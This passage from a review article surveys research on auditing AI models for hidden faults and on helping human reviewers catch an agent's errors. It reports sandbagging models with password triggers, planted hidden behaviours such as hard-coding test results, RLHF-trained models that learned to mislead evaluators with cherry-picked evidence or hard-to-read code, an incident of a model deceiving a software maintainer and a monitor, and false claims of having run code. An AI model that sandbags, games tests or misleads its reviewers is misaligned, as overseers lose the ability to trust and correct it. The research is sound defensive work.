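White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models whose training against confession used only rewritten replies. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. On KTO-trained models, investigators with white-box tools did nearly four percentage points worse than those with no tools. The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with KTO, where 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and the best raised it by only 2.1 points.

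The winning tool, scaffolded text completion, also performed much better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two document-trained groups. Its overall rate was 58 percent across four groups of equal size, so it averaged only about 31 percent on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents may well reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a document, so this tool is particularly suited to faults planted that way.

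Even these rates overstate how well the investigators would do in a real audit. An investigator gets ten guesses and succeeds if one is right, but a developer given ten suspicions by a real auditor would still have to find out which one was true. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

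### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They showed each tool's output to a judge that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Investigators never called the unscaffolded text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, even though it was useful. When they could prefill the model's response, they often started it with words the model would probably have used anyway. The scaffolding helped because it produced many varied prompts, so the investigator didn't have to think of them.

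Other tools distracted the investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without a tool, and in half of these runs they used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped them identify one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But they found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

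The investigators also struggled to turn clues into the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. A judge who knows the answer would see this as a strong clue, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, Petri's summaries of a model that grows peppier during a conversation described its rising enthusiasm, which the investigators mistook for sycophancy.

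Some clues did help the investigator. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool. It succeeded in 8 runs when it could follow up on autoencoder features about governance and regulation, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internals.

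A detection rate therefore describes a tool as used by a particular investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, a developer who reports that its tool "surfaces" hidden behaviours should also report how often an investigator who didn't know the answer found it.

### Finding the motive without the training data

In Anthropic's game, the only team without access to the model's training data failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to test whether natural language autoencoders could make up for the missing data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original game. To succeed, it had to discover that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

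Anthropic reports that the investigator won 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no training data, and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. In a typical win, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions at points along the reply, and found one that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model biases.

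This is an advance, since earlier tools had not reliably solved the task without the data. But earlier work helped the researchers choose which layer to train the autoencoder on. It had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so they used a layer there. When they trained autoencoders two thirds of the way through, the depth used in their main evaluations, the results mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to read.

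The researchers also changed the grading rules from an earlier study to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change seems fair because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it means the results aren't comparable with the earlier study's.

The investigator did better with only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the revealing documents, than with the data from every stage. When it had all the data, it seemed to assume that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

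### Games that include sound models

Measuring false alarms requires including some models without planted faults. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such a game at AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team built five models. Two sandbagged, imitating a weaker model unless the input contained a secret password. One of these passwords was indenting the model's tool descriptions by two spaces instead of four. The other three models had no planted faults, but two of these had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

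In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three models that were not sandbagging, and the only model it declared fit to deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

One of the wrongly accused models was a copy of the weak model that the blue team used as its trusted reference. The red team had added layers that did nothing, which made the copy look larger. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, so it read ordinary mistakes as signs of deliberate failure.

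The probes had pointed to Cedar across many tests, but the team didn't trust them because it had seen the double negatives trigger them in other models. It had no clean way to correct for this.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a task and looked for a jump in its score, which would suggest that the model had been hiding an ability. This exposed Cedar and lowered the team's suspicion of one sound model. But another sound model improved by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time to train the second sandbagger on the relevant task and dropped its correct suspicion of that model. It ended with two correct answers out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

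The results probably exaggerate how easily auditors accuse sound models. To win, the blue team had to rate each sandbagger at least 90 percent likely to be sandbagging, which encouraged confident accusations. The red team had also designed the odd habits to mislead the blue team. In a trial game without such habits, the blue team accused no sound model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate rates.

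They recommend removing sandbagging rather than trying to detect it. Training on a single correct example of the task brought out the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. A developer could therefore train a model this way before measuring its abilities, without first deciding whether it had been sandbagging. The method may work less well on a model that has its own reasons to underperform, because a password lock may be easier to undo.

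### What a clean audit is worth

With both rates and an initial estimate of how common the fault is, an auditor can calculate what a clean result tells her. Suppose that 10 percent of models like the shop's agent have a hidden fault and that the audit wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models. If d is the detection rate, the chance that a model with a clean result is faulty is

P(fault | clean) = 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95]

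Among 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. An audit that finds half the faults passes 50 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so 5.5 percent of the models that pass are faulty. An audit that finds 12 percent of the faults passes 88 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so 9.3 percent of the models that pass are faulty, only slightly below the initial 10 percent.

| Detection rate (percent) | Chance of a fault after a clean result (percent) | Chance of a fault after an alarm (percent) |
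| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 9.3 | 21 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 53 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 67 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 69 |

A clean result brings the chance of a fault below 1 percent only if the tool's detection rate is above 91 percent. A weak tool is more useful when it raises an alarm than when it finds nothing. At a detection rate of 12 percent, an alarm doubles the estimated chance of a fault, which may justify a closer look.

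The 10 and 5 percent are assumptions, and the 5 percent affects how far a clean result should lower the estimate. If the audit flagged half of all sound models as well as half of all faulty ones, a clean result would leave the estimate at 10 percent. AuditBench and the experiments on the chocolate-loving model included no sound models, so they don't show whether 5 percent is realistic.

Repeating a weak audit would find more faults but also raise more false alarms. The 12 percent detection rate comes from repeated attempts on a single model. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 18 would find the fault about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁸ ≈ 0.90). At a 5 percent false alarm rate, however, 18 attempts would also flag about 60 percent of sound models at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60), so the auditor would need another way to check the flagged models.

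Repetition is less useful when a tool's average detection rate covers many different faults. A rate of 50 percent could mean that the tool has an even chance of finding any fault on each attempt, or that it always finds half of the faults and never the rest, in which case further attempts find nothing new. AuditBench's results lie between these two cases. With no extra tool, the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in 94 percent of runs and the deference to users in 27 percent.

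The auditor should also check that her tools work on the model she is auditing. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes such a check for a different kind of audit, which tests whether later text can affect a model's output at an earlier point. The researchers injected known faults into each model and accepted a clean result only if their method found those faults. Without this step, they would have published three false clean results for models that had not loaded properly.

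The shop's developer could run a similar test by training a harmless fault into a copy of the agent and giving the auditor both versions without saying which is which. If she misses the planted fault, her clean report on the original is weak evidence that it has no faults.

### Would the tools find a natural fault?

All these rates are for planted faults, and natural faults may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a network, which may make planted faults easier to spot. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers may be harder to catch than natural ones, because the red team trained the behaviour directly into them. A model that arrived at underperforming through its own reasoning might write that reasoning down, where a monitor could read it.

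It is difficult even to say which test cases involve genuine deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They illustrate the difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

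A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably does so by learned reflex rather than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think the same of AISI's earlier password-locked models, and Taylor's sandbagging models work similarly. A detector that catches one of these behaviours might miss the other.

Role-play can also make dishonesty hard to measure. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The test would count this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing.

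Training a false belief into a model doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to check that the model holds the belief, which is harder if the model has also learned to hide it. Even simpler planted behaviours need checking, because an investigator who finds nothing in a model that barely shows its planted behaviour may be right. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried a new method on the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. They first filtered the models by how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour, using criteria they had fixed in advance, and used seven of them. AuditBench's main results use the larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did in the developers' own tests.

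Smith and colleagues' argument concerns beliefs and intentions, so it applies less to tests of behaviour. A programmer can see in the code whether an agent hard-codes test results, whatever the agent intended, and most of AuditBench's 14 behaviours can be observed in a similar way. The argument applies much more strongly to claims that a detector can recognise scheming or a hidden objective.

Researchers can also plant faults in several ways and test whether a tool works on all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones. A tool that succeeded on all four of their groups of models would deserve more trust than one that succeeded on a single group, but no tool has yet succeeded reliably on all four.

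A more direct reply is to test the tools on natural faults. Kane and colleagues train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it more readily. They score this as

R = behaviour score after restricted training / score after unrestricted training

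They first tried this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a planted behaviour, and the other was a sound control. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish the two models, but restricted training could in all five pairs.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Nobody planted this fault. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger it, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims of running code and 0 for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging, but an auditor must already have a behaviour in mind to use the method, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

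Natural faults also make a biased sample, because researchers can test a tool only on faults that somebody has already found. Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, the invented code runs and AuditBench's invented user messages all left visible signs. A tool's detection rate on faults like these is probably higher than its rate on faults that leave no visible signs.

The incidents of 2026 offer more realistic material for studying strategic deception than the role-plays that Smith and colleagues criticise. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project. But even after many reruns, Anthropic and AISI could not settle whether it believed its own claims that its targets were simulated, so a researcher would still not know how to label the case. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can yet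 test this. A developer would want evidence that a detector works before halting a release because of its alarm.

Until researchers have better test cases, an auditor should give a range instead of a single detection rate. Suppose she uses scaffolded text completion and, generously, treats AuditBench's success rates as detection rates. With the same 10 percent initial estimate and 5 percent false alarm rate, a clean result would leave a 1.7 percent chance of a fault if the shop's agent resembles the document-trained models (d ≈ 0.85) and a 7.5 percent chance if it resembles the conversation-trained ones (d ≈ 0.31).

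## How explanations change the judgment of reviewers

The programmer who reviews the agent's patches has a detection rate and a false alarm rate too, and the agent's explanation can change both. A useful explanation would help her reject more faulty patches without rejecting more sound ones. Asking how much she trusts the agent doesn't measure this, because her trust can rise while she misses more faults.

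### Experiments with simpler models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. When the formula used just two features, people who saw it were better at guessing its predictions.

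Seeing the formula behind apartment price predictions did not make people better at catching its mistakes. The formula priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect information overload, since someone studying the coefficients may not notice that the apartment is odd.

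Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that found explanations helpful, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so the best policy would have been to leave the people out. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI and an unassisted person did about equally well. On beer reviews, people alone judged the sentiment correctly 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as influential reached 88 percent.

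That small change was the net result of two larger ones. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, an explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

### Explanations from language models

Two later studies report separately how often people accepted a language model's right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot got them wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 people in each condition. In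 both studies, half the AI's answers were wrong.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (percent) | Wrong answers accepted (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| | Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| | Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
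| | Summary of it | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the first study, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, adding explanations would raise people's overall accuracy from about 63 to 72 percent, but people would also accept 83 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 78. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement but miss the increase in accepted errors. Explanations also made people more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65 to 28 percent.

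In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought seems to have helped them, since they accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation, but with about 100 judgments per condition, its 7-point advantage over no explanation has a margin of error of at least 14 points.

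Their participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful 83 percent of the time and the actual chain of thought 56.5 percent of the time, even though a different model had written the argument after the AI answered. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with a model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors.

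Explanations can help reviewers a great deal on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law-school admission questions with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5 percent right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 percent right. People given explanations also recovered from 47.5 percent of the model's errors, more than with any other kind of support.

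The difference may lie in how easily people can check the explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. A reader can compare an argument about a logic question with the passage on her screen, but may be unable to check a derivation in advanced chemistry. In Kim's study, people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

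### Reviewing an agent's work

People who review an agent's work usually have much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed this, although the browser showed that it had added only two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

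The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. The study had 12 participants, so it could have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a situation close to the shop's. They had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a defect the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the fault or misread evidence that did.

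These are short exercises with unfamiliar code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. A programmer who knows the code might catch more errors, but she might also check less carefully after the agent has produced a hundred good patches.

### Text selected for approval

The risk is greater when the system under review writes the explanation and its developer has trained it on people's approval. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, half in a plain style that reviewers accept 40 percent of the time and half in a confident style that they accept 70 percent of the time. Reviewers accept 55 of the answers. Training that rewards acceptance could lead the model to always use the confident style, even if it has no intention to deceive anyone. Reviewers would then accept 70 of the 100 wrong answers.

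In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this effect under ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model, and the researchers used one for question answering about long passages. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

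After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programming model's programs, although the programs' correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by about 18 points. For question answering, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65 percent after it. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests.

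The researchers also tried a probe that had detected a deliberately planted backdoor almost perfectly. On these models it did no better than chance, which supports the worry that a tool's results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may differ for today's agents. But tight time limits are realistic, since a programmer with 30 patches to review may not spend ten minutes on each.

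### Training answers that a weaker checker can assess

If training can make wrong answers harder to catch, it might also make right answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover is instructed to be either helpful, writing correct solutions, or sneaky, writing wrong ones that look correct.

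Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. The prover's reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier rates poorly. After each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it learns to recognise tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. The method worked with verifiers trained using about a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover. Much smaller verifiers made the training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

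To test whether this helped people, the researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people could check them as well as the original model's solutions, and more of them were correct. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

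It is less certain whether people also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions. A pilot suggested that they did, but its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The method needs problems with known answers for training, and it makes a solution checkable without showing how the model found it. The shop could accept that trade for a single patch. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, but the paper does not yet measure the benefit to people. Ordinary development may be making models' reasoning less legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models and found that the best-performing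 models produced some of the least useful ones for weaker models trying to finish the same tasks.

### Debate

Another approach also shows the reviewer the opposing argument. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI adviser, who argues for a single answer, right or wrong. The shop's programmer is in a similar position to the consultancy judge when she reads only the agent's explanation.

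For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it near 50 percent (51.3 before and 48.8 after). An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found a gain from debate (6.9 percent) and none from consultancy.

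The comparison is less decisive than the gain suggests. The debate group started about 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was ahead by 9 points, but the margin of error is about 14 points with roughly 100 people per condition. Guessing would give 50 percent, so an accuracy of 57.6 percent is also far from reliable.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief about the topic, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that results from human judges apply to automated reviewers. A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer, as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in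 RLAIF* (2026) found that debate helped when AI judges supplied the training feedback, but that result doesn't show whether human reviewers would catch more errors.

### Procedures for a review

The programmer can read the bug report and the patch, then write down whether she would merge it and why before she opens the agent's explanation. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, people estimated every price before anyone saw the formula, and those who then saw it were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. The early estimates may not be the reason, however, because the evidence for their effect comes from comparing experiments that could differ in other ways.

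Direct tests of similar measures have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, the measures reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did, but that three of them failed in a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessments. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people tend to find the most effective measures frustrating, so a busy workplace may stop using them.

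Giving reviewers something specific to check has better support. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed a randomly chosen subset of 800 people a warning that an apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms for its bedrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer did detectable harm. In Kim's study, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though people opened a link in only about 28 percent of cases.

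In the shop example, a specific claim would be "this test fails on the old code and passes on the new". The programmer should also add a case of her own, such as a customer with exactly 20 orders, because the agent may have chosen a test that its patch happens to pass. This advice is a reasonable extension of the experiments, but none of them tested it. Asking the agent for the best argument against its own patch is also reasonable, though Palod's small study is the only direct support for it here.

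Planting known errors is one way to estimate how many faults a reviewer misses. Suppose a colleague slips 20 faulty patches into the review queue over several months, and the programmer catches 14. Her estimated detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 48 to 85 percent. If she also caught 7 real faults in that time, there were probably about 10, of which she missed 3. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. The colleague must also keep the planted patches off the live site and count how many sound patches the programmer rejects.

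In an experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues used planted defects to measure reviewers' performance. They didn't test whether planting defects regularly keeps reviewers alert, so for now the practice is useful to the shop as a way to measure reviewers.

**Using several reviewers and collecting their votes before they talk can improve accuracy.** When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments by vote after a debate, groups were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65.3 percent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 to 63 percent. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of data collected for other conditions, but they are plausible. If three independent judges are each right 57.6 percent of the time, their majority is right about 61 percent of the time.

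The gain from adding reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. Three programmers who read the same persuasive explanation may all overlook the same fault. A software team could give one of them only the bug report and the patch, and look more closely whenever that reviewer disagrees with the others. No study described here has tested that arrangement, but it takes little effort to try on patches with planted errors.

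## Proving properties of the model, its output or its container

A persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to overlook a fault. A program that checks proofs accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The shop's programmer used similar reasoning by hand to prove one line of the patch correct. Proving something about the agent itself is much harder, because it is a language model with billions of weights. An auditor can instead prove something about the model's output or its sandbox.

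### A network small enough to prove by hand

A verifier needs a model f, a method of proof and a specification, usually of the form

for every x in X, P(f(x)) holds

Here X is a set of inputs and P is a property of the output. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of one dog photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and P might be "the label is dog". The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

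Take a network with two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. She can't test every value of x because there are infinitely many.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each part could take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

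She does better by splitting the inputs at x = 0.5, where the second unit becomes active:

- From 0 to 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- From 0.5 to 1, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Therefore y always lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves that it is at most 0.6. The split works because she then knows which formula applies in each half. Interval arithmetic on the upper half alone would still give an upper bound of 1 for y.

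A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. For example, ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, which gives

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side can reach 1 when α = 0 but is always 0.5 when α = 1, so a verifier that adjusts α can prove the claim without a split. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier also has to split some units.

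### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable lines with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The problems included these:

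| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The pictured car is at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same label after changes to one or more pixels |

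The table lists what researchers entered, whether or not the tools solved it. It shows that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, since a large network with five inputs may be easier to verify than a small one with thousands. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to a language model. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, is about 350,000 times as large.

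Even image classifiers trained to be easy to verify can be proven reliable on far fewer images than they label correctly. One such network labelled 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 percent of the set that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. One tool did so 94 times and still finished fourth, although a wrong answer lost 150 points and a right one earned 10. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict that a property holds is harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with each such verdict.

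Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that actually runs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* dismisses such proofs as irrelevant to the real system. That is too harsh for the small network above, where the proven maximum of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.1, far more than any rounding error. His objection is stronger when a property only just holds. In the competition, the same input could break a property in one program and satisfy it in another because the two rounded differently.

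### Why "harmless" is hard to specify

A faster verifier would still need a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the reader's circumstances and much else, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Verifying that would require reading the chatbot's beliefs reliably from its activations, which present tools can't do. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

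One benchmark in the competition shows how much progress researchers have made in verifying language classifiers. It covers medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn each into 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained all the results. The verifier then had to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the right label to every point in the box.

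Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that the researchers didn't generate may also fall outside the box. The specification is exact, but it only approximates the goal of recognising the question however the user phrases it.

### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

An accurate account of how a network works can reduce the number of cases a proof has to cover. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers that the researchers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could prove this figure by testing the models on every one.

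To find shorter proofs, they first worked out what the models do. Each model weights every number in the input and mostly copies the numbers with the most weight. The weight grows about 3.4-fold when a number rises by one. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 gets roughly 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 percent, of the weight, which is just enough to outweigh the three 39s combined.

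Because of the models' structure, a model that is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, must also be right on mixtures of them. The proof can therefore skip the mixtures. Other shortcuts replace parts of the model with a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more weight", and assume the worst case for whatever the pattern leaves out.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved (percent) |
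| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Add further shortcuts | 2 million | 70.2 |
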